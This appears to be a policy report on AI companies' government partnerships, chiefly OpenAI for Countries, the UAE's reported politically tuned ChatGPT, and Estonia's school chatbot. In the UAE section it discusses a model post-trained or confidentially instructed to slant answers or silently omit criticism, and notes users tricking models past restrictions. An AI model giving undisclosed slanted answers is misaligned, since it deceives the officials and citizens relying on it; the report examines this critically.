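# How AI companies' partnerships with foreign governments shape safety norms

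## The programmes and how they could spread safety practices

A foreign government that signs an agreement with a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) usually receives some mix of computing capacity, cheap or free access to a chatbot, training for its teachers and officials, and help from the company's engineers. Most of these agreements date from 2025 and 2026. In this report, "host government" means the foreign government that signs, and "home government" means the government of the country where the developer is based. The home government is often involved in the agreement too.

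These agreements might bring safety practices, along with software, to countries that lacked them. A safety practice is something a developer or user does to reduce harm from AI, such as testing a model before release or reporting an incident. The agreements could also lead host governments to make demands of the companies. The signed texts alone rarely show whether either has happened. Many are memorandums of understanding (MoUs), which state what two parties intend to do together and usually have no legal force.

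### What OpenAI offers, and to how many

OpenAI has gathered its agreements into a named programme, OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) launched it on 7 May 2025 with a short founding text, *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, which contains five offers:

1. Data centres inside the partner country, which would help keep the country's data under its own control.
2. A customised ChatGPT for citizens, adapted to the local language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services.
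3. Continued work on safety and security controls for the models, including the physical security of the data centres.
4. A national start-up fund, with money from local investors and from OpenAI.
5. Investment by the partner country in Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI had announced that January with Oracle, SoftBank and President Trump.

The last item is really a request. In the item on safety, OpenAI promises to keep improving its own controls but does not ask host governments to test models, report incidents or train anyone in careful use. In May 2025, readers could have learned very little from this about which safety practices the programme would export.

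The founding text does set a political aim, which is to spread what OpenAI called democratic AI. One of its examples was preventing governments from using AI to amass control. At the launch, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted that people in the United States and elsewhere disagree widely over what the phrase means. The programme's first project did not clarify what it meant, since it went to the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it hoped many more projects would follow.

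Governments say they want "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls. The parties disagree over whether this requires local data, local hardware, a local model or legal authority. OpenAI's first offer covers local data and hardware but doesn't transfer the model, or authority over it, to the country.

OpenAI aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026), an OpenAI report, listed eleven partner countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Malta, Singapore and Chile have since joined, bringing the total to at least fourteen by mid-November 2026. A generous count of eighteen would include Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago, which belong to the programme's education branch but were not among the eleven.

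None of these totals deserves much weight. Reuters (2026), in *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use*, reported that each deal has its own structure, and some of OpenAI's main partners are companies, such as the software firm SAP and its subsidiary Delos in Germany and the data-centre builder NEXTDC in Australia. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called her country the first in Latin America to set up a direct collaboration with OpenAI, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026), although Argentina had been on the list since January. She may have been counting only agreements that a government had signed. A listed project also may not be running. OpenAI paused its British one in April 2026, according to *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026).

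The programme's contents have also changed. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, announced new offers in education, health, skills certificates, disaster response, cybersecurity and support for start-ups. George Osborne, a former British chancellor, runs the programme for OpenAI. His "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and what most people do with them, and he proposes to close it through more, and more skilled, use. This change matters for the spread of safety practices because a course for teachers or civil servants may affect what thousands of people do with a model's answers, while a data centre affects where the model runs.

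Other companies work with governments differently. Anthropic has no branded programme and signs agreements country by country. It agreed a memorandum with Britain in February 2025, and others with Australia and Rwanda followed. Google sells governments cloud computing, including a version that runs cut off from Google's own network, and its laboratory Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to give British scientists priority access to some of its research models. Microsoft mainly supplies governments with cloud services and office software. When it invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in April 2024, the two firms gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances on security and responsible use, a much firmer commitment than a memorandum. Microsoft has also promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A government that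 buys cloud services can sue under its contract, while one that signs a memorandum relies mostly on the company's goodwill and its wish to avoid embarrassment.

### Five routes for a safety practice

A safety practice could pass between a developer and a host country through rules built into the product, clauses in an agreement, joint testing, the training of users and officials, or the company's advice on national law. These routes differ most in who can change the rule later, and the host government's degree of local control depends on who that is. Local control is the power to inspect, change, refuse or replace an AI system without the developer's consent.

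Rules built into the product take effect fastest, since nobody in the host country has to agree to them or even notice them. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, its public document on how they should behave. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that certain limits in the Spec, including a refusal to enable mass surveillance, apply in every deployment, and that localisation (adapting a model to a country's language, laws and culture) may not override them. Developers also set usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with their models, and can enforce them by cutting a customer off.

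OpenAI can change both documents. Its internal process for revising the Spec considers feedback its teams receive from people around the world. That feedback may well include a host government's views, but the government has no vote on revisions. A Chilean or Estonian official who disliked a revision could complain or stop using the product.

Washington can exert influence in a different way, by deciding who gets the product at all. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models on national security grounds, according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, reported that the company had negotiated an end to the controls by the end of the month, but the White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model,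 GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. When OpenAI for Countries launched, Axios had noted that the American government would help determine where the technology could go. A ministry that relies entirely on a foreign product's built-in limits for safety can therefore lose both the product and its safety practice through a decision it had no part in.

Clauses in an agreement at least require two parties, but how much they matter depends on the kind of agreement. OpenAI reached two in November 2026 that are near opposite extremes. Its memorandum with Chile is not a contract. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reported that it sets no investment or purchasing commitment and that the parties will agree later on what each side provides. A joint committee is to meet monthly at first and review priorities, training and risks.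 Cooperativa reported that the committee will judge success by time saved, service quality and user satisfaction. A ministry could score well on all three while its staff pasted confidential files into a chatbot, so safety will depend entirely on the committee's risk review.

Abu Dhabi's deals go further. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform through government, business and education, and a separate system that helps officials check permit applications against regulations. Officials can trace each assessment to the regulation behind it, and they remain accountable for the final decision. An Abu Dhabi government department runs the project, and a first version is already used for food imports. This makes a safety practice, human review of the system's conclusions,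 part of a procedure that the host government administers.

The parties to an agreement can amend it together. Under a memorandum, either party can also let a clause lapse, usually with no consequence beyond some bad publicity. A binding contract makes leaving more expensive for both the host and the company.

Clauses are also the clearest way for a host government to convey its wishes to a developer. BetaKit's *OpenAI managing director says Canada an "obvious place" for data centre* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and nearly two dozen other operators signed the Canadian government's framework for developing data centres. Ottawa set the terms and the companies agreed to them. The framework is non-binding, so it has the same weakness as Chile's memorandum, but with the roles reversed.

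Joint testing involves far fewer people. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Some have been renamed, including Britain's, which is now the AI Security Institute. In its partnership with the British government, OpenAI agreed to develop a programme for sharing technical information with the institute and to explore joint research on security. In joint testing generally, a company gives government evaluators access to a model, sometimes before release. The evaluators run their own tests, and the company gets the results while it can still act on them. Each side may learn the other's methods. The institute can change its tests at any time, but unless a statute requires otherwise, the company decides which version of the model the evaluators see, how long they have access, and whether to delay anything because of their findings.

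Training reaches the most people who might have to change how they work. Under the Chilean plan, courses for civil servants may cover how to verify a model's output, protect sensitive information and keep a human in charge, and the ministry also wants to train trainers. OpenAI presents the partnership as support for responsible adoption in public administration. Malta has paired free access to ChatGPT with a public course on AI. In OpenAI's announcement, Malta's economy minister said this should give every citizen the confidence and skills for a digital world. In Singapore, OpenAI has promised to work with the government and local partners on skills.

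The published evidence about training mostly measures attendance and enthusiasm. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that over 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed training in AI readiness, and that 44,000 active users among them and their colleagues had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in an early university survey said that they were more productive. These figures show that teachers attended and found the tool useful, but not whether they check its answers more carefully than before, which a safety practice would require. The company reporting them also has an interest in wide use. OpenAI is working with Estonian and American researchers to study how AI affects learning among more than 20,000 students, and has committed to publishing the findings. The study will provide better evidence, though more about learning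 than about safety.

Whoever writes the course materials can change what the courses teach, and that may be the company, the ministry or both. A ministry that has trained its own trainers can rewrite the course without asking anyone. Neither side can undo habits that civil servants have already formed, even if the agreement ends, so training that does form habits has a more lasting effect than product rules.

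When a company advises a government on national law, the government keeps the formal power to decide. The legislature can take the advice, ignore it or reverse itself later, and the company can only lobby. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged leaders not to cede their responsibilities to AI laboratories like his own and asked governments to set global standards for deploying the technology. Any influence a company has comes earlier, when the government is deciding how to categorise the risks. A government with few specialists of its own may adopt a developer's categories simply because nobody else has offered any, and later amendments then start from those categories.

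A newer initiative falls between advice and training. In August 2026 OpenAI offered a package worth $5 million to bodies that oversee how democratic governments use AI in national security. Diario TI's *OpenAI destinará US$5 millones a supervisar el uso gubernamental de IA* (2026) lists training, technical support and credits for OpenAI's services, and reports that the overseers, not the company, would control the evidence and conclusions. OpenAI had not named any participating countries, admission criteria or formula for dividing the money. One difficulty is that an overseer trained by a supplier may later have to examine that supplier's system. OpenAI responds that the tools should work with other companies' models where feasible, and concedes that overseeing governments is a job for elected officials and public institutions.

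A single partnership can use several routes at once. Chile's combines a product with built-in rules, a committee that reviews risks, and courses. If Chilean civil servants are checking chatbot answers against the original documents in two years, it may be hard to tell which of these led them to do so, or whether Chile's own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, would have had the same effect without the partnership.

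### Norms, company rules and laws

Checking an answer is a practice, and it becomes a norm when other people expect it. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), defined a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Identity matters because people expect things of a doctor or a ministry that they would not expect of a passer-by. Finnemore and Sikkink also explained that outsiders can recognise a norm because breaking it draws disapproval and those who break it tend to offer excuses. A safety norm is therefore a safety practice that others have come to expect and would criticise a developer or user for omitting.

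A company rule doesn't depend on such an expectation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, binds Anthropic because the company adopted it, and the company can rewrite it. A law comes from a legislature, and courts or regulators enforce it whether or not anyone agrees with it. A company rule, a law and a norm can all support the same practice. A developer might test its models because its own policy and a statute require it, and because other developers and the press would be outraged if it stopped. If the company dropped its policy and the legislature repealed the statute, the norm would still last for as long as people objected to developers not testing.

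Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a critical mass of states to adopt it. Other states then follow in a cascade, partly for the sake of their reputation. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink's examples included votes for women and the protection of the wounded in war.

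AI partnerships fit this account only in part. A norm entrepreneur has to persuade people, whereas a company can build rules into its product without persuading anyone. If a national version of ChatGPT refuses a dangerous request, this limits what millions of people can get from it, even if no one in the country has adopted a view about refusals. On this reading, product rules produce compliance without any norm. However, Finnemore and Sikkink allowed that repeated behaviour can become an expectation. People who have used a careful chatbot for years might be indignant when a rival is careless, and their indignation would be the beginning of a norm. Both accounts are plausible, and deciding which is right in a given country requires evidence from that country.

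### Three tests, and an example

To find out whether a partnership has spread a safety practice, it helps to ask whether anyone in the host country adopted the practice, whether that adoption can be traced to the partnership, and whether the practice would last if the company left or changed its policy.

Partnership agreements could include incident reporting. For example, a ministry of education that gives its schools a chatbot could agree in writing with the developer that teachers will report harmful answers, such as one that encourages a distressed pupil to hurt himself.

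Adoption requires teachers to use the company's reporting button, or the ministry to appoint someone who reads the reports and acts on them. The written clause and the button are not enough on their own. The number of reports is the obvious evidence, but a total of zero is hard to interpret. It might mean that the chatbot caused no problems all year, but more likely no teacher knew where to send a report. An inspector would have to ask a sample of teachers to find out.

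Even if the reports do come in, the partnership may have had little to do with it. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, so a Greek or Estonian ministry might have set up its own channel with that law in mind. Schools may also have had a procedure for harmful websites and simply added chatbots to it. An investigator could check whether the reporting began before or after the agreement, whether the ministry's form repeats the company's wording, and what officials say they were copying. Comparison with a similar country that has no partnership would also help, but it would be imperfect because governments that sign these agreements may already have been keener on AI, or more worried about it.

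Whether the practice would last is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what happens after the company leaves until it does. The current arrangements offer some evidence. If every report goes to the developer's portal and the ministry keeps no copy, reporting will end when the contract does. If the ministry has written the duty into its school regulations, or into the conditions that any future supplier must meet, the duty has a good chance of surviving a change of supplier. The public's reaction would be even more revealing if the developer announced that it would no longer accept reports from schools. Demands for an explanation from parents and newspapers would show that reporting had become a national norm to which the developer was answerable, while indifference among teachers would show that it had only been a feature of the product.

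These questions can have different answers. A ministry may report incidents diligently, and keep doing so under every later supplier, for reasons unrelated to the partnership. The country then has the norm, but the company deserves no credit for it. Or the partnership may clearly have started the reporting, which then stops when the free subscriptions end. The same questions apply when a host government has asked something of the company. They are then whether the developer changed what it does, whether the request was the reason, and whether the change would outlast the agreement.

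## The United Arab Emirates: a ChatGPT adapted to local law

OpenAI's first national partnership was in the United Arab Emirates, where the law restricts what people may say, although the agreement was about computing infrastructure. OpenAI announced the project, Stargate UAE, in May 2025 and named as partners the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, the American firms Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They planned a 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates agreed in turn to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

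According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the cluster will stand on a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). OpenAI expected the cluster to be able to serve people up to 2,000 miles away, an area that would include up to half the world's population.

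OpenAI also announced that the Emirates would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It said this meant people across the country would be able to use its technology, and did not mention what ChatGPT could tell them about subjects that Emirati law restricts.

### What is running now

Soon after war broke out in the Gulf, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", an executive at a state AI company said in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and the newspaper described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. But in September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Emirates were replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites because Iran had named the campus as a target. Both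 accounts could be right if the dispersal mainly affects later phases. As of mid-November 2026, neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced that the first phase is in service.

The food-import system in Abu Dhabi's November agreements already runs OpenAI's GPT models on computers inside the UAE, The National reported. The published descriptions don't identify the data centre, so this isn't evidence that Stargate UAE has opened. Abu Dhabi calls the project a step towards the world's first "AI-native" government. But Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* notes that this is a goal, that only one pilot exists, and that nobody has announced how many other services will follow. The other November deals, with the sovereign investor Mubadala and the national oil company, cover investment analysis and energy.

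### The version for the government

On 6 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's G42 were building a ChatGPT tuned to the Emirates' language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI had not announced the project, but its officials told Albergotti that it was for the country's government to use.

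Some parts of the report are more certain than others. OpenAI confirmed who the users would be. The companies were still working out the details, and Albergotti wrote only that the product "may" restrict content. The claim that the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's came from one unnamed person who had worked on the project. It is plausible because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, which makes a request from G42 hard to tell apart from a request from the state.

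Training a new model from scratch for each country would cost far too much, so OpenAI takes the finished model and trains it further on selected material, a step called post-training. This can teach a model the local Arabic dialect. It could presumably also teach a model to avoid a subject or favour one account of it, which would be harder to inspect than a list of banned words because the tendency would show only in the answers. Post-training would not be a fully reliable way to censor, however. Albergotti pointed out that a model's answers are somewhat unpredictable and that users sometimes trick models into dropping their restrictions.

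Ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the Emirates alongside the government's version. OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when a restriction applied.

Little has emerged since about the reported government version. The state news agency's account of the November agreements, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention it. Two days later Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, described nearly three years of cooperation in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) and did not mention it either. The companies may have dropped the project, may still be working on it, or may have absorbed it into OpenAI's five-year agreement on the Frontier platform with Inception42, a G42 company.

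### Limits for every deployment and promises to consumers

OpenAI published its localisation rules on the same day as Semafor's report. OpenAI officials had spoken to Semafor, so the timing was probably deliberate. Some of OpenAI's commitments cover every deployment of its models, while others cover only the products it offers directly to consumers.

OpenAI's universal limits explicitly cover OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also will not allow anyone to use them for manipulation, "targeted or scaled exclusion", undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic processes. It commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

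OpenAI promises that localising the consumer version of ChatGPT may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT should say in each affected response what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the content itself. It should also mark anything OpenAI has added.

A version built for a government most likely falls outside the consumer promises. Officials would use it through accounts that their ministry controls, or through an application that G42 had built on OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies put OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages API developers, and administrators of an organisation's ChatGPT accounts, to follow the consumer principles, "though we do not require it". OpenAI reasons that the principles may not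 make sense everywhere and that anyone can still use the consumer product. This is sensible for an airline whose chatbot discusses only flights, but less reassuring when the customer is a government that may want its officials to receive one version of events.

The commitments can also be read the opposite way. OpenAI set out both groups in a post about adapting AI for governments and introduced them as rules that apply everywhere its models are deployed, so an Emirati official who read the post quickly could conclude that OpenAI had promised him a notice too. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI also promised never to use system messages, the instructions that it adds to a conversation itself, to compromise objectivity intentionally in "first-party deployments like ChatGPT". A ChatGPT that OpenAI supplied directly to a ministry might count as one of these. But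 the promise is about system messages, and Semafor described post-training. A model trained to prefer the monarchy's account would repeat it without a system message. OpenAI's wording leaves this gap, perhaps unintentionally.

The Model Spec is looser than the February post in two respects. First, its edition of 27 October 2025 bars localisation from overriding the Spec's binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The post repeats the rule without the exception, although its promise to disclose legally required omissions implies one. Second, the Spec's red-line principles contain only a general commitment to be open about significant changes, including those due to local law, and do not require a notice in every response. OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mostly cover teenage users and how models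 should handle false premises and describe their own abilities. Both mention unspecified minor edits but no change to the red lines or localisation, so the wording has probably survived.

OpenAI's rules also included the exception for legal compliance more than three months before Semafor's report made the Emirati version public, so the project cannot be shown to have caused the exception. Earlier talks with G42 or with other governments may have influenced it, but no published evidence shows this.

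The universal limits have no such exception. A law that ordered a ministry to use the model for mass surveillance would conflict with them, but a law that only forbade a subject would not. Making the model follow a political line is a less clear case, because OpenAI prohibits manipulation without defining it in the list of red lines. Ministries have always told their staff the official position, and an official who knows that a chatbot follows it is in much the same situation as one reading a press briefing. If he believes the answer is neutral, the word "manipulation" fits much better. An undisclosed slant might therefore breach a limit that binds every customer, even where OpenAI does not require disclosure as such, and OpenAI would have to judge whether its own customer had breached it.

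### One question, put to both versions

Suppose a country bans criticism of its ruling family, and someone asks ChatGPT for the main arguments for and against letting the ruler's relatives run state companies. This law is hypothetical, as was Semafor's example of a ban on promoting LGBTQ+ content.

In the global ChatGPT, the user should see the arguments in favour, followed by a notice that the response leaves out criticism of the ruling family because local law prohibits it. If the law forbade the whole subject, the notice might be the entire answer. OpenAI's promises are in some tension here, since localisation is not supposed to change the balance of facts, and leaving out one side does. OpenAI has to rely on the notice to reconcile them, because a reader who knows that one side is missing is at least less likely to mistake the other for the whole debate.

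Outsiders can check this version by asking the question many times from inside the country and many times from abroad, in Arabic and English. One attempt from each place would prove little because the model's wording and emphasis vary. If the criticisms appeared regularly abroad but were regularly missing inside the country without a notice, OpenAI would have broken its promise. The test needs only ordinary accounts, although anyone asking from inside the country might be taking a legal risk. A user cannot judge from a single answer whether the notice is complete. The February post contains no promise to publish how many notices OpenAI issues in each country or which laws prompt them, information that would make the check far easier.

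How the restriction reached the model would determine what an official sees in the government version. The ministry or G42 could, for example, give the model a written instruction. Under the Model Spec, instructions from the customer who built the application outrank those from the user, and the customer may explicitly override the default of objectivity. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps such a change visible. It is visible to whoever writes the instruction, but the user may never see it.

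The Spec gives the official some protection. A model must not quietly follow an instruction in a way that misleads the user. In OpenAI's example, a customer permits only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should tell the user that it cannot answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. By the same principle, the model should tell the official that it can't discuss criticism of the ruling family. But the rule does not apply when the customer has marked the instruction as confidential. The model should then avoid confirming or denying that the instruction exists. The official might get a refusal with no explanation, or an essay on the advantages of family management that doesn't mention that anyone disagrees.

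The other way to adapt ChatGPT is post-training, which weakens the protection further because there may be no instruction for the model to acknowledge. Readers also can't tell from the Spec how the resulting model will behave, because OpenAI describes the Spec partly as a target and says its models do not yet fully follow it.

The official could ask the ordinary ChatGPT on his phone, where he would see a notice that the subject is restricted, but he would first need some reason to suspect his office software. Researchers and journalists without an account could not test the government version. OpenAI has published scenarios for measuring how well its models follow the Spec, but only OpenAI, G42 and the ministry would have the access to run them on this version, and none of them would gain much by publishing an unflattering result. A citizen whose complaint an official had researched with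 the tool would be even less able to check it, because he might not know that a chatbot was involved.

The same gap could arise in schools. Inception42's five-year agreement with OpenAI covers education. If pupils used ChatGPT through accounts their school administered, OpenAI would again encourage the consumer principles without requiring them. Pupils are less likely than officials to know what the textbook answer leaves out.

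Abu Dhabi's traceable food-import assessments show that it can build disclosure into a system when it wants to. A tailored chatbot could similarly name the law behind each omission, even to users inside a ministry.

### What OpenAI keeps for itself

In its security note for the programme, *Our Approach to Security*, OpenAI says that no person or organisation gains access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval, wherever the computers are. It also promises continuous oversight of those who have access, with monitoring and audits. An Emirati engineer at the data centre might need OpenAI's permission to do part of his job, even in a building owned by an Emirati company. If the campus becomes a network of smaller sites, OpenAI will have more buildings to secure and probably more people to approve.

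OpenAI also evaluates the risks before it deploys each new model, and warns that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". The Emirates could therefore have the chips, the electricity and a signed agreement, and still not receive the newest model. The US government also has influence here, since OpenAI says it works with the American authorities that oversee export controls.

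The Emirates can refuse the model or stop using it, but as far as the note indicates, they cannot inspect or change it without OpenAI's consent. This is a strong safeguard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who copied them could run the model without any of OpenAI's limits.

It is a much weaker safeguard against a slanted chatbot. OpenAI evaluates risk under its Preparedness Framework, which deals with the dangers of highly capable models, and training a model to praise a monarchy does not make it more capable. It is also unclear whether a version with some extra training would count as a new model and trigger an evaluation. Under the note, however, OpenAI either does the post-training itself or approves the people who do it, so it could hardly claim later that it could not have known what the Emirati version had learned.

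The note is also in tension with the project. In it, OpenAI writes that it wants to offer countries an alternative to authoritarian AI that governments use "to consolidate power", but a chatbot that taught officials the ruling family's political line could be described the same way.

### Does adaptation legitimise censorship?

American technology companies have complied with foreign censors for years. Albergotti mentions Facebook, Google and Apple, which have all had to remove content to operate in some countries. OpenAI can fairly reply that it did not invent the practice. But the critics' case is stronger against a chatbot than against a search engine, because a search engine that removes a link leaves the remaining pages unchanged, while a chatbot writes the answer itself. If OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a government's political outlook, it helps write that government's case and lends it the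 credibility of a product people also consult on other subjects.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that generated text reaches every part of society, so even small changes to the stories a model tells can have lasting effects. This is plausible, though the article doesn't measure these effects. Once the best-known AI company has built such a version for one government, other governments can ask for the same terms, and a refusal becomes harder to explain. OpenAI's dependence on Emirati money, including an October 2025 investment from the G42-backed fund MGX, could also make it harder to refuse.

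The practical argument for adapting ChatGPT is that if OpenAI withdrew, people in the Emirates would lose its help with homework, contracts and medical questions without gaining any freedom to criticise anyone. Albergotti expects plenty of business from people who want to be more productive and don't want to ask politically sensitive questions. Withdrawal would also remove the notices. Users learn from them that information exists and that a law is keeping it from them, which they would not learn from a silent filter, and some will look for it elsewhere.

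Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine. An unrestricted one may be better for a dissident than a ChatGPT with notices, because it can answer the forbidden question. Albergotti thinks governments will find such models harder to control than social media, particularly as they become small enough to run on a phone. The safety objection is that no company can withdraw a downloaded model from someone who uses it to plan an attack. The same freedom works against the public when a government uses the model. The Emirates have spent years developing their own models, and a ministry could train an open one to follow any political line, with no red lines and no supplier able to cut it off.

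These arguments support the global ChatGPT fairly well, provided that the notices appear as promised. They do much less to support the government version, because they defend disclosed limits and OpenAI does not require disclosure there. OpenAI also has alternatives to withdrawing. It could keep ordinary ChatGPT in the country, with its notices, and decline to build a version with a political line. The Emirates might then train an open model instead, without whatever protection OpenAI's universal limits offer against persecution and surveillance. The strength of that protection depends on whether OpenAI would cut off a government that broke the limits, which it has not yet had to show in the Emirates. OpenAI could also build the government version on condition that every omission carried a notice, for officials as well as for the public. This would take little engineering work, since OpenAI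 has already promised consumers the same notices, and the defence of disclosed limits could then apply to the government version too.

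## Estonia and Malta: rules for using AI in schools and public courses

The United Arab Emirates also belongs to Education for Countries, the branch of OpenAI for Countries that works with schools and universities. OpenAI launched it in January with seven other members: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Italy's conference of university rectors (OpenAI, 2026). Singapore joined in May. Members get ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions, along with teacher training and OpenAI certificates, and they take part in joint research on learning. Teachers usually get access first, and school pupils follow in small pilots.

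Most chatbots carry a warning that they make mistakes, but most users probably stopped noticing it long ago. A school can turn that warning into a duty by requiring pupils to check answers, requiring teachers to show them how, and taking marks off essays that cite nonexistent books. New teachers then learn the rule from colleagues, who may not know or care that a software company once gave the same advice. Estonia has tried something like this in nearly all its upper secondary schools, and Malta has tried it with a course for anyone aged 14 or over.

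### Estonia's question-asking tutor

Estonia's programme is called AI Leap, after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into the country's schools in the 1990s. President Alar Karis initiated AI Leap, and a private foundation runs it. The education ministry pays half of the pilot year's €4 million budget and private donors such as the telecoms company Telia pay the other half, according to *AI Leap*, an Apolitical case study written with help from AI.

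In February 2025 OpenAI announced that Estonian pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades would have ChatGPT Edu by September. Teachers got their accounts in time for the school year, but pupils had to wait until late January 2026 because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until parliament amended the law in December 2025.

The pupils' app runs on ChatGPT Edu, but if a pupil asks for an essay on the Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT simply writes the essay. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as asking pupils to explain their reasoning and prompting them to catch their own mistakes. The programme keeps testing the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls short. The app answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

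Some of the changes concern safety. Ivo Visak, the former head teacher who runs AI Leap, says that pupils treat chatbots as diaries and mix schoolwork with personal troubles. Visak has therefore been pressing the suppliers to localise their protections for under-18s, Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. A distressed pupil in Tallinn needs the Estonian emergency number, 112, and local youth services, rather than advice to call 911. Apolitical reports that the app can now recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the pupil to Estonian services. Estonia apparently got the safety practice it asked for, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has done the same for pupils elsewhere.

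So far, the adaptation has focused more on how the app teaches than on what Estonian pupils have to learn. *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026) lists fitting the app to Estonian curricula among the tasks for the programme's second year.

AI Leap has deals with both OpenAI and Google, and teachers received premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research also wanted to offer a European chatbot. In The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap*, Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, said that it had negotiated with the French company Mistral, but Mistral's product wasn't ready. She said the ministry would negotiate with any European developer whose model met its criteria. Anthropic took part in early talks, according to the ministry's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, but did not help develop the app.

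Estonia has also started to compare suppliers' models itself. The Institute of the Estonian Language now tests language models on safety and on Estonian language and culture, and plans to add school subjects. With its own test results, a ministry can rely less on suppliers' claims about how well their models work in Estonian.

### Who sets the Estonian rules

OpenAI's contract with AI Leap is not public. Members of parliament asked about it in September 2025, while preparing the amendment. A justice ministry official confirmed that the contract existed but said it was not public because the foundation is a private legal entity. One member, Margit Sutrop, replied that she still wanted to know how the contracts protected pupils' privacy.

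The minutes of that meeting, published by the Riigikogu (2025), Estonia's parliament, set out the chain of responsibility. The school decides why it processes pupils' data and is legally responsible for doing so under European data protection law. It signs a contract with the foundation, which processes the data on the school's behalf and uses OpenAI to do so under the second, unpublished contract. A head teacher is therefore responsible for how OpenAI handles pupils' data, but may never have read the terms.

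The Innovator reported some of those terms, saying that OpenAI and Google had agreed not to train their models on pupils' data and to store the data in agreed data centres. It described these as agreements with the government, but officials told parliament that OpenAI's contract was with the foundation. Whether the government or the foundation signed the contract determines who can sue if something goes wrong.

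The draft law that the officials presented applied to any AI application a school uses for teaching, whoever makes it. It allowed pupils' data to be used only for teaching and limited how long the data could be kept. The education minister could add safeguards by decree, but only parliament could loosen the rules. Automatic grading would need separate, explicit legal rules, and the draft gave schools no basis for using a chatbot to support or monitor pupils' mental health. Visak told Thian that the law also treats a pupil's chats as private correspondence, so a teacher cannot read them without the pupil's consent, even if the pupil has written something alarming. This protects privacy but makes pupils somewhat less safe, since the chats may contain the only sign that a pupil is in trouble.

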